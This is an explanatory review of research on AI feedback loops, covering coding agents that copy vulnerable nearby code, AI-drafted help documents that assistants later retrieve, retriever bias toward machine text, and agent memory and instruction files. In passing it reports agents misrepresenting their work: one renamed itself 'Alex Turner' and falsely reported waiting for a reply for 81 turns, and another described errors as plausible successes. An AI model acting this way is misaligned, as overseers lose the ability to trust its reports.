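Soon after GitHub Copilot began suggesting code in 2021, researchers noticed that nearby code affected its suggestions. Pearce and colleagues tested Copilot in situations where security mattered and found vulnerabilities in about 40% of its suggestions. *Comment Traps* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate for Python fell from 36.54% to 27.25% in a later replication. Pearce and colleagues also found that adding a secure or vulnerable example to the prompt changed the security of Copilot's next suggestion, according to *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). Current agents find such examples without anyone adding them to the prompt.

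### How much code models write

In 2025, Google and Microsoft each reported that AI wrote more than 20% of their new code (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026, *Debt Behind the AI Boom*). By April 2026, Google's figure was 75% (Sun and colleagues).

Other measures give very different results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a customer-support software company that attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI by April 2026. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging it into the shared code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations with AI projects and found traceable AI use in 17% of them by the end of the study.

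Part of the difference is that many agents leave few traces. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for agents' accounts, signatures and configuration files. They counted more than 320,000 agent commits (saved sets of changes) a month by April 2026, which they treat as a lower bound. In an earlier snapshot, searching only for Claude Code's own account found 3.3% of the Claude Code commits identified by all the methods combined. So an engineer who wanted to stop agents from copying machine-written code often couldn't identify it.

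### The same task with secure or insecure code nearby

Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested a single pass of the loop. They gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of similar code elsewhere in the repository.

In one experiment, agents built small web services in a project that already contained up to five others. The 96 tasks covered 24 services in each of four programming frameworks. The new service did not depend on its neighbours, so an agent could ignore them. The researchers chose neighbours that shared at least one possible type of vulnerability with the new service, and prepared secure and insecure versions of each. An attempt succeeded if the new service worked correctly and withstood a set of attacks.

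Compared with having no neighbours, insecure neighbours lowered the success rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. The same habit of copying can therefore improve a code base. All three agents in this experiment, which ran on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3, showed both effects.

The researchers also created 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. They removed a section of code that had once contained a memory-safety bug, an error that lets a program read or write memory it should not. The agent had to write the missing section from a description of what it should do. Similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check in only one task of each pair. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the old bug no longer triggered it.

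The effect was much larger here. Across five agents, the success rate was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%. The agents had to read the surrounding code to fill the gap, which probably made them more likely to follow it.

The figures of 3.4 and 35.4 points are not directly comparable. The 3.4 points are the harm from bad examples compared with no examples, while the 35.4 points are the difference between good and bad examples, because a real project has no neutral version to measure from. The gap between good and bad examples for the web services was 7.8 points. The C and C++ tasks were also chosen from bugs with similar code elsewhere in the project. An automated search found a possible match for 253 of 804 bugs, and the researchers checked about 50 of these by hand. The 35.4-point gap therefore applies to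 tasks with a close precedent in the repository, and the average across all programming work is probably smaller.

The agents seemed to copy particular flaws rather than become careless in general. When the neighbouring services had only vulnerabilities that could not occur in the new one, security changed only slightly and inconsistently. When the researchers told agents to follow the project's style, five relevant neighbours had a stronger effect than one, whether secure or insecure.

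#### Warnings and reviews

Asking agents to follow a project's structure and style, an ordinary request in software development, can strengthen the copying. Without extra instructions, the gap between secure and insecure C and C++ projects ranged from 25 to 49 points, depending on the agent. With this request, it widened to between 39 and 55 points.

A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code, or a general reminder to write secure code, narrowed the gap to between 11 and 32 points. With the security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time when similar code was secure, but only 68% of the time when it was insecure. In the web-service tasks, agents given the warning also benefited less from secure existing code than agents told to follow the project's style. The warned agents appeared to rely less on all existing code, whether secure or insecure.

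The researchers took C and C++ code in which three of the agents had reproduced the old bug, and asked each agent in separate conversations to review the code and to explain it. The agents identified the bug in 69.9% of reviews, so lack of knowledge was not the main problem. In 76.5% of explanations, they attributed their choice to other code with a similar vulnerability. An explanation after the fact may not give the real cause, but the controlled comparison supports this one.

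Agents rarely mentioned the bug before anyone asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in 11.8% of the vulnerable implementations and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did. A separate review step could therefore stop many flaws from becoming examples for later agents. But the researchers asked for reviews only of code they knew to be vulnerable, so they did not measure how often reviews would wrongly flag safe code.

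### Flaws in code that no longer runs

Programmers often disable code by turning it into a comment, which the computer skips but a coding assistant may still read. Huang and colleagues examined 6,403 popular Python repositories and found commented-out code in 84.62% of them. About a fifth of the commented-out lines they could analyse contained a detectable defect.

To test the effect, they collected 1,000 Python files with known defects. They cut the defective code out of each file, put it back nearby as a comment, and had GitHub Copilot and Cursor fill the gap. Both assistants wrote more defective code, up to 58.17%, than they did with unrelated commented-out code or none at all.

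The assistants could still complete the faulty pattern when the researchers deleted the second half of the commented-out code, so they were doing more than repeating the comment word for word. Labelling the comment "Vulnerable" made little difference, and telling the assistants to ignore it reduced the defects by at most 21.84%.

The experiment used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old models, so the size of the effect may not apply to current agents. The defects it covered included maintenance problems as well as security flaws. But commented-out code is easy to overlook as a source of defects, because a program's tests exercise only code that runs. If an agent repairs the help desk's employee search and leaves the old version as a comment, every test can pass while the next agent can still read the flawed code.

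### Whether flaws build up in real projects

These experiments show that agents can copy a flaw once. For flaws to compound, agents would also have to copy the copies, and do so faster than people or agents removed them. Field studies can show how many flaws enter a project and how long they last, but they can less easily show whether one flaw led to another.

Liu and colleagues studied 302,579 commits with clear signs of AI authorship in 6,299 public repositories. They ran automated checking tools on the code before and after each commit. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, for a total of 484,366 problems. Almost 90% of these were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily stop it working. Others were more serious. In one project, the agent Devin used an undefined variable, which would cause an error whenever the program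 reached that line. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

The AI commits also fixed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

Of the problems the researchers could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the code. The number of surviving problems passed 100,000 by February 2026, but this growth could simply reflect the rapid increase in AI commits. The survival rate was 22.8% for problems more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old. If the older and newer problems were similar, most repairs happened early, and problems not fixed by then tended to stay. A manual check found that about one in seven reported problems was not real.

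#### Comparisons with human code

Liu and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their results don't show whether people would have left fewer problems. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents with 4,027 from people. The human pull requests came from repositories that agents also used, during the same period in 2024 and 2025. Kraishan then tracked the merged changes for 90 days.

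Developers reverted, or undid, 11.5% of the human changes. The rate was 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code had rates between 10.5% and 12.5%, which were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. No agent's changes needed more follow-up work per line than human changes. A pattern associated with security problems appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code's rate was higher, at 9.5%, but its pull requests were about eight times the typical size.

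Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, reached a similar conclusion from 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and the same number by people. The agents' changes were about as likely as human changes to introduce bugs, or less likely. In a larger set of 9,428 agent pull requests, the proportion that developers accepted stayed fairly stable while each project used agents. A rapid decline in code quality might have lowered that proportion, though less strict reviewing could have hidden the effect.

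These findings don't rule out that agents add more security problems than they remove, because people may do the same. Agents might also have received easier or more clearly defined tasks. The comparison could also miss a feedback loop, because people and agents work on the same code. If flaws left by agents made everyone's later work worse, both groups would decline and the difference between them might not change.

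#### Twice the output and less human review

He and colleagues followed 802 developers at the customer-support software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. In their more cautious estimate, which removes changes that affected the whole company, the researchers attribute an increase of about 46% to AI use.

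The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But bug fixes per developer grew faster than other work. The researchers estimated that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They could not tell whether the additional fixes addressed old bugs or new ones introduced by AI.

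People also checked less of the code. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also found that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line changed, on both AI pull requests and others.

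This weakens the evidence from reverts, because developers can undo only the mistakes they notice, just as help-desk staff can correct only the ticket categories they check. The revert rate also misses flaws that cause no immediate trouble, such as an omitted security check. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not capture defects, incidents or maintainability well enough to rule out hidden problems.

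*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) proposes a study comparing technical debt in human and agent code across software releases. It presents hypotheses and methods but no results. Agents will rewrite old bug fixes, and the researchers will measure whether the agents' versions accumulate debt faster. Under the plan, each agent starts from the human-written code that preceded the original fix. The study could therefore show whether agents' fixes contain more debt, but it may not capture what happens when agents build on their own earlier work.

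### Experiments in which agents inherit their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents extend their own programs through three to eight stages. The benchmark contains 36 programming problems with 196 stages in total. At every stage, the agent received new requirements and the code from the previous stage, but no record of the earlier conversation, so it had to get any information about past decisions from the code.

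The researchers measured verbosity, the share of lines that were duplicated or matched patterns of wasteful code. They also measured structural erosion, which rises as a program's logic becomes concentrated in a few complicated functions. Each function's weight is its complexity score, based on the number of separate paths through it, multiplied by the square root of its length. Erosion is the share of total weight in functions with a complexity score above ten.

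Erosion increased in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding options to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. Erosion increased in only 53% of 473 human-maintained repositories over their histories. Agents' erosion scores rose about five times as much per stage as those repositories' scores did per sampled commit. This comparison is rough, because a stage that adds a major feature to a small new program is different from a commit to an established one.

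Telling agents to avoid wordy and overcomplicated code improved their initial code but generally did not slow its decline in quality. With GPT-5.5, the instruction reduced average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages that passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT-5.4 was the only model whose code improved from start to finish with the instruction.

Messy code is a problem for a later agent only if it makes the next task harder. The benchmark cannot isolate that effect, because its later stages had different requirements and no agent attempted them from cleaner code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison using 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks, built from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third tasks twice, once starting from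 the developers' solutions to the earlier tasks and once from their own.

In one sequence, an agent's first change handled its input incorrectly and failed tests that the agent could not see. The agent solved the next task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it reused the faulty logic and failed. Across 1,996 paired attempts, the share of tasks solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when agents built on their own work. It was lower for all ten combinations of coding software and model.

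The condition of the inherited code made a large difference:

| Code that the agent inherited from itself | Success on the next task, compared with starting from developers' code |
|---|---|
| All cases | 5.6 points lower |
| Already failed a test from an earlier task | 7.6 points lower |
| Passed all earlier tests, and the next task still needed solving | 2.7 points higher, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

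Two-thirds of the inherited repositories already failed an earlier test. From those starting points, only 1.9% of attempts ended with the code passing every test up to that point. Agents therefore tended to carry old mistakes forward, but Pan and colleagues found no general disadvantage in building on agent-written code that worked. Some earlier changes may have helped. In an exploratory finding, an agent tended to succeed more often and process less text when it had already edited functions that the next task required it to change.

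The findings of the two experiments can both be true, because code can become more repetitive and complicated while remaining usable for the next small task. The maintenance sequences had only three tasks, the original developers typically changed 17 lines per task, and half the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines of code. Poor structure might cause problems only in larger programs or after more changes.

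Pan and colleagues recommend that agents make sure all earlier tests pass before they finish a task. That would stop many mistakes from spreading, but only if the project has tests that detect them. In the experiment, the agents could not see the tests that revealed the inherited failures. A real project may have no such tests, particularly for security flaws that do not affect normal use.

Neither experiment tracked whether vulnerabilities multiplied, but the ETH Zurich results allow a rough calculation. Suppose that GPT-5.6 Sol writes every addition to a C program, each time following one similar piece of existing code chosen at random. If every failure in the experiment counts as a vulnerability, the model writes vulnerable code 9% of the time after a secure example and 58% of the time after an insecure one. The loop gain is the difference, 0.49, and the vulnerable share of the code eventually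 settles at about 18%, however secure the program was at the start. The number of vulnerable places would still rise as the program grew.

The 18% figure is not a forecast, because a real agent may read several examples and the experiment used tasks where copying was especially likely. But the calculation shows that even strong copying need not lead to runaway growth. Sun and colleagues leave the long-term development of real code bases to future research. A direct test would plant a flaw in some copies of a repository but not others, have agents extend every copy many times, and count the new instances of the flaw after each round.

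## Internal documents that assistants write and later retrieve, from 2023

A program's tests can catch some of the mistakes that coding agents copy, but help pages, procedures and policies have no such tests. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, companies began using language models both to search these documents and to write them. If the same assistant does both, it can retrieve its own mistakes as sources, as with the article on temporary passwords.

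### What managers report

In TechTarget's *AI slop*, Adnan Masood, chief AI architect at the IT services company UST, described seeing teams use a model to draft help articles, publish them, and then add them to the material the model retrieves. Within a month, Masood said, the system was retrieving its own filler instead of the company's knowledge. Masood attributed the decline to the retrieved material, not the model. Erik Brown of the consultancy West Monroe told TechTarget that when companies fill their help pages with AI text, staff escalate more questions even though there are more articles.

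Harvard Business Review published two articles on the subject in June 2026. According to Herrera (2026), in *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside*, the articles call the problem "knowledge decay" and put the cost of redoing poor work at $9 million a year. That figure does not measure the accuracy of a company's documents.

These accounts come from people who see many companies, though Masood and Brown also work for firms that sell technology advice. Neither gives the share of articles that were wrong before or after a model began writing them. As of late 2026, no company appears to have published such a measurement. More detailed evidence comes from experiments and from one system whose engineers have described how it works.

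### How Tencent turns support tickets into procedures

*SiriusHelper* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that Tencent introduced in September 2025 for users of its internal big-data platform. A user whose database query fails can ask the assistant for a diagnosis. If that doesn't help, the user opens a ticket and an engineer takes over. Once the ticket is resolved, it becomes source material for the assistant.

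A language model first screens the ticket and discards it if the problem is unresolved, comes and goes, or has only a temporary workaround. Next, a model drafts a procedure that lists the symptoms, root cause, and steps for investigating and fixing the problem. An editing step checks the draft against the original conversation and keeps only the best-supported cause. The system does this three times for each ticket, and a reviewing step counts how many drafts agree on the cause. If enough agree, the system selects one and either adds it to its store of procedures or merges it with a similar one.

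In one case, a job failed with an error about a badly formatted date. An engineer suggested that a column's type might not match its data, the user replaced the column, and the job ran. All three drafts listed the mismatch as the cause. The store already had a procedure for the same error, which listed unexpected characters in the data as the cause, so the system merged the two into one procedure with two possible causes.

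For specialised problems, the assistant is designed to search these procedures first, then the company's technical documentation, the web, and finally the model's general knowledge. A procedure that a model has just drafted therefore takes priority over the technical documentation.

The procedures seem to help. On 100 difficult tickets, the assistant found the right root cause 73% of the time, compared with 63% when the researchers removed the procedures. Experts wrote some of the 679 entries and models drafted others, but Shen and colleagues don't report how many there were of each or how often the model-drafted ones were wrong. They also don't say whether, before the test, they excluded procedures that were based on the test tickets.

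#### What agreement between drafts can show

When three drafts agree, the model has read the ticket the same way three times. That is evidence against errors that vary between attempts, such as an invented cause, but not against a mistake in the ticket itself or one the model makes every time.

Suppose each draft has an independent 10% chance of inventing the same wrong cause. All three drafts would then agree on it for only one ticket in 1,000. Suppose instead that one ticket in ten is misleading. For example, an engineer might have restarted a server while the user was replacing a column, and the restart fixed the job. Every draft would blame the column, and all of these wrong procedures would pass the check.

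The researchers also ran the models at a low temperature in their experiments, which makes output vary less. If the drafting step used the same setting, the drafts would be more likely to agree, so their agreement would be weaker evidence.

The design has safeguards beyond this check. The procedures start from problems that people solved, so the source often includes an engineer's diagnosis and a user's confirmation that the fix worked. Experts review the drafts that don't agree. Each procedure is labeled with its source ticket and whether a person or the software wrote it. The assistant shows this information with its answers, so an engineer can trace and correct a bad procedure. The help-desk article about passwords had none of these protections.

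Still, an engineer's solution may not be fully independent of the assistant, because on-call engineers use the chatbot too. If one of them pastes its diagnosis into a ticket, a wrong procedure could become the source for another. Shen and colleagues don't measure how often engineers do this.

#### Fewer tickets, fewer new solutions

After the assistant was introduced, tickets fell by about 20.8%, adjusted for growth in the platform's use. This is a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so other changes may explain part of the fall. In one week, a third of questions ended without a ticket, though that may include users who gave up. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a knowledge base in rapid decline, and they are the opposite of the rising escalations that Brown described.

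Fewer tickets also mean fewer new human solutions. If the platform would otherwise have produced 1,000 tickets, engineers now handle about 792, and the assistant can learn only from those. Nothing is lost if the other 208 would have repeated known problems. But if a software update makes an old fix needlessly slow, users who follow it still get their jobs running and don't open tickets, so no engineer records the faster fix.

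If the update completely breaks the old fix, users will open tickets, engineers will find a new solution, and the assistant can learn it. Failures that users don't notice go unrecorded and uncorrected, as with selective labels. Even after a new ticket gives a different cause for a familiar error, the outdated diagnosis can stay in the procedure, because the merging step adds the new cause beside the old one.

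### When a model's answer becomes its source

Tencent's assistant receives a steady supply of human solutions. In Druck and Smith's simulations, which had no such supply, about four in five runs ended with near-identical answers. The simulations used three designs, which differed in how quickly the model's own articles displaced the original web pages.

In the fastest design, the researchers replaced every source after the first round with articles based on the model's latest answers. In the second, they replaced one original source per round. In the third and most realistic, they kept the original pages in a searchable pool, added one new article per round, and used a search tool to choose the ten most relevant passages. The table shows how often answers from GPT-5.2 Chat had collapsed by the end.

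| Design | Questions comparing named things, such as restaurants | Other open questions, such as how to improve a personal brand |
|---|---|---|
| Replace all sources, 10 rounds | 88.1% | 91.2% |
| Replace one source per round, 20 rounds | 88.1% | 94.7% |
| Add one article per round to a searchable pool, 30 rounds | 77.2% | 75.4% |

For the comparison questions, collapse meant that all ten answers in a round named the same things. For the other questions, it meant that every pair of answers the researchers sampled were paraphrases of each other. According to the published counts, 126 of the 1,528 runs, or about 8%, had already collapsed before the model saw any of its own text. The control runs did not collapse, so the increase after that is hard to attribute to chance.

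In the second design, replacing a single source with self-authored text was enough to collapse answers to 22.8% of the comparison questions. The figure was only slightly higher, 28.7%, when the researchers replaced every source.

#### A preference for its own text

In that round, the model received articles it had written itself and cited 38.9% of them. It cited 9.4% of the original pages that a detector classed as AI-written and 7.4% of those classed as human-written. AI authorship therefore made little difference to citation rates unless the model itself was the author.

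The model may have cited its own articles more often partly because they answered the question more directly. But when the researchers compared only sources with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model still cited 38.2% of its own articles and 13.3% of the originals. In a further analysis that adjusted for eight measures of quality, self-authorship raised the chance of citation by 26 percentage points.

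The quality marks came from GPT-5.2, a closely related model. Druck and Smith chose it to test whether the model's own idea of quality explained its choices. They could not tell whether the model favoured its own style or favoured content that matched the answer it would have given anyway. They also haven't tested whether one model favours another's articles, which would matter to a company that drafts documents with one model and answers questions with another.

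#### From the web to a help desk

These questions were about the public web, and most had no single right answer, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" The researchers left out factual questions because identical answers to those would be correct. At a help desk, every employee should get the same answer, and the danger is that this answer is wrong. For example, an assistant might tell all of them that a temporary password lasts 24 hours when it lasts eight.

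The simulations don't measure that danger, but they suggest that chance affects which answer survives. In nine runs of the question about streamers, a different set of names survived each time. Across the comparison questions, items mentioned in every first-round answer still disappeared by the end about 7% to 10% of the time. A correct answer that is common at the start could presumably disappear too.

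The lack of new human writing also makes the simulations less like a company, which keeps receiving complaints, tickets and corrections. Druck and Smith's employer, Graphite, is a marketing firm with a tool that tracks AI systems' answers, so it has a commercial interest in how published articles affect those answers. Druck and Smith have released their raw data, so others can check the results.

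Despite these differences, the experiment closely matches the practice that Masood described, in which a model retrieves articles it drafted.

### Why search tools select machine-written pages

An assistant can cite a document only if its search tool finds it. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) studied this retrieval step at the search company NAVER in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. They collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions. They then used a small language model to combine the pages into new articles written to rank well in searches, and added these to the pool one at a time.

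They tested two ways of ranking the pages. One was BM25, a standard method that matches words, and the other was a language model.

| AI-written share of the pool | AI-written share of the top ten, BM25 | AI-written share of the top ten, language model | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
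| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

Both methods selected a higher proportion of AI-written articles than the pool contained, yet the accuracy of the answers barely changed. Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy". A company that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed that most of its sources had changed.

Accuracy stayed stable because the AI-written articles were right more often than the originals, 67% of the time compared with 52%. This was probably because each combined information from several pages. Every AI-written article drew only on original pages, not on earlier AI-written ones, so the experiment covered just one pass of the loop. The researchers inferred a loss of variety from the share of AI-written sources but did not measure variety directly.

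They also added misleading articles with false names and numbers. At the two highest levels of contamination, these articles made up 19% to 24% of the top ten results under BM25. The language model ranked almost none of them in the top ten, and the model that wrote the answers rarely cited them. This suggests that language models can filter out crude falsehoods, but a help article with one wrong number and an otherwise sound explanation could be harder to filter out.

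#### What the search tools learn from relevance labels

Many search tools use a neural retriever, a model that converts questions and passages into lists of numbers and compares them. Developers often train retrievers on passages that people have labelled as relevant to particular questions. Huang, Bi and colleagues argued in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (April 2026) that this training can itself create a preference for machine-written text.

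Researchers tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that paired human-written passages with machine-written versions of the same content. All five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured the machine-written versions in every collection, although some differences were not statistically significant. General-purpose retrievers and those trained without relevance labels gave mixed results.

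The researchers then trained three of the unlabelled models on relevance labels. One of them, SimCSE, had favoured human text in 13 of the 14 collections. Afterwards, it favoured machine text in 13 and had no preference in the other. The other two models changed less uniformly, but both ended up favouring machine text in most collections.

Passages that people marked as relevant tended to be more predictable, word by word, to a language model than other passages, and their vocabulary was slightly more specific. Machine-written text differs from human text in the same two ways, so a retriever trained on these labels can learn to treat both features as signs of relevance and later score machine-written passages higher for having them. Both features correlated only weakly with the retrievers' scores, so they are probably a small part of what the retrievers learn.

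In a further test, the researchers drew the irrelevant passages used in training from passages that were relevant to other questions, so the relevant and irrelevant examples shared many features. On a scale where one means a complete preference for machine text, the average preference fell from 0.097 to 0.023, but the retrievers also became worse at finding relevant passages.

Whether a company's assistant has this bias depends on its retriever. Tencent's retriever combines word matching with a general-purpose model, and models of that type gave mixed results in these tests. Machine-drafted text at Tencent gets its clearest advantage from the search order that the company's engineers chose.

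### Instruction files that coding agents write for themselves

Some software projects include a file of instructions for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It may describe how the project is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. Agents typically read the file at the start of every session, and many can also write it. More than 60,000 public repositories had one by early 2026.

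*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. Four coding agents attempted 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from less well-known projects whose developers had supplied instruction files. The agents worked with no file, with one written by a model, or, for the second set of tasks, with the developers' own.

Model-written files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5% on the first set of tasks and 2% on the second, but both changes could be due to chance. They also raised the cost of each task by 20% and 23%, respectively. Developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4%, which could also be due to chance, but they did significantly better than the model-written files. Files from stronger models weren't consistently better.

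The agents followed the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. Nearly all the files from three of the four models described how the project was organised, but such descriptions did not help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

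The lack of benefit may be because the agents already had most of the information they needed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested two agents on real code changes and also found no effect on success. The agents failed because they couldn't implement the change correctly, not because they lacked knowledge of the project. The paper also cites an experiment by Lulla and colleagues in which instruction files made agents work faster and generate less text, so the higher costs may not apply everywhere.

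The agents followed the files closely, which matters for feedback loops because a wrong instruction could affect every later session, including one in which an agent updates the file. Gloaguen and colleagues did not test this. Their agents wrote each file once, from the existing code, and never revised it after working under its instructions.

### Agents that keep notes on their own work

An agent's memory is also an internal document, though often no person reads it. After a task, the agent may save a record of what it did or a general lesson for next time. Xiong and colleagues found that their agents did better when they stored only checked answers, and also measured the harm from storing unchecked ones. They compared their driving agent with ordinary memory to a version whose memory stored the correct route in place of whatever the agent had done. The agent with ordinary memory fell behind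 immediately.

General lessons carry an additional risk because the agent has to guess why it succeeded or failed. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to examine an object under a lamp in a simulated house. According to a lesson in its memory, the task was finished once the object sat beside the lit lamp. The record of the earlier attempt contradicted this, but the agent had only the lesson. It followed the lesson and failed a task it could solve without memory.

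Lee and colleagues looked at 355 similar failures, in which an agent had solved a task in all three attempts without memory but failed with it. A language model acting as a judge linked 52% of the failures to the memory's contents. In 70 of these cases the stored item was wrong, and in the rest of these the agent misapplied a valid item or overlooked a better one. The other 48% had no clear link to memory. Agents also fail some familiar tasks by chance, and when the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved.

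Memory was still useful overall. Average success across eight sets of tasks was 79.5% without memory, between 80% and 82% with three existing memory methods, and 87.0% with the researchers' own short lessons. It rose to 90.2% when the agent could follow a link from each lesson to the record behind it and check the evidence before acting. Tencent's procedures have similar links, but they are for engineers to follow.

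Lee and colleagues built each memory once, from attempts made without any memory, so mistakes could not circulate. *More Memory, Worse Agents* ran the loop for ten rounds, with agents adding to their memories from work those memories had already influenced. It compared agents that stored their lessons with agents that wrote new guidance for each task, used it once and threw it away. Both groups kept records of their past attempts.

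| Model and type of task | Success with guidance discarded | Success with guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the guidance worked better in all four settings. That doesn't prove that errors had passed from one lesson to the next, because a stored lesson can also do harm if it fits the new task poorly. Storing lessons could still be better than having no memory. Across nine combinations of model and task, agents that relied on stored lessons succeeded 49.0% of the time on average, compared with about 41% for ReAct, which keeps nothing between tasks.

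Checking the lessons before storing them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 screened each lesson, the success rate on the shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0% for agents that relied on stored lessons. But when the researchers gave the approved lessons to agents that normally wrote fresh guidance, the rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. The approved lessons stayed fixed during that test, so the fall doesn't show whether errors were also passing from one round to the next through the agents' records.

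## Why the damage becomes visible only after deep integration

The claim that feedback loops surface only after long and deep integration combines three stages that can be far apart in time. A loop starts when a system first receives its own output as input. Its effect accumulates as more errors return. Someone may notice the effect by comparing the result with evidence from outside the loop. At the help desk, the loop started when the assistant first answered from its own article on temporary passwords, and the effect accumulated as the assistant copied "24 hours" into other articles. The company might notice only months later, when a technician traces a complaint back to the page.

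A mistake and the failure it causes can be far apart even within one task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through a run, and the failure came another 67% of the run later. Part of this gap arises because the researchers date a failure to the faulty final output or the end of the run. But 72% of the runs contained evidence against the mistake before they failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The paper also describes an agent that needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch such mistakes in time, and a language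 model annotated the runs.

The date of discovery can also depend on when someone starts looking. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes a coding agent that worked on one research project for eight months. Its searchable memory went into use on 24 May, but monitoring began only on 2 July. The monitor recorded at least 21 failures on its first day and 85 by 30 August, 84 of them in the first three weeks. Nobody knows how many similar failures went unrecorded in May and June. The failures were software faults, not false facts, and the account comes from the person who ran the project.

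An agent's own reports may not reveal the damage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, cites an eight-week review of one such agent in production, in which the model had described errors as plausible successes.

### Small shares and slow cycles

In a pilot, a model has written few of the documents it reads, so few of its mistakes can re-enter its input. Suppose an assistant updates a company's help pages and introduces 5% new error in each cycle. Suppose also that an error it inherits from its own earlier text has a 90% chance of surviving each update. The loop gain is then 0.9 times the share of inputs that the assistant wrote.

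| Share of inputs the model wrote | Loop gain | Where the error settles | Cycles to complete about 90% of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.045 | 5.2% | 1 |
| 20% | 0.18 | 6.1% | 2 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 7.8% | 3 |
| 60% | 0.54 | 10.9% | 4 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 17.9% | 7 |
| 95% | 0.855 | 34.5% | 15 |

Raising the model's share from 5% to 40% adds less than three percentage points of error. Raising it from 40% to 80% adds ten.

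At a 5% share, the loop adds only about 0.24 points to the fresh error. If staff checked 1,000 items at random, chance would typically move the measured rate by about 0.7 points, so they would probably miss the increase. A longer pilot would let them check more items but would not make the effect larger, because the error almost stops rising after one cycle.

At an 80% share, the error takes about seven cycles to complete 90% of its rise. That is 21 months if the company updates its pages every quarter, but a week if it updates them every night. Even with quarterly updates, the damage need not stay hidden for 21 months, because the error reaches 8.6% after the first update and a check of 1,000 items would probably reveal the increase.

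Feedback through training is usually slow. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that developers freeze today's language models before release, so the models learn nothing from their users until the next update. A mistake can't return through training before that update, but it can affect the next answer if it returns through a help page.

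The calculation uses a constant survival rate. The rate could rise as the model's share grows if people check a smaller fraction of the work, as they did at the customer-support software company that doubled its code output.

### Unlisted users and borrowed test data

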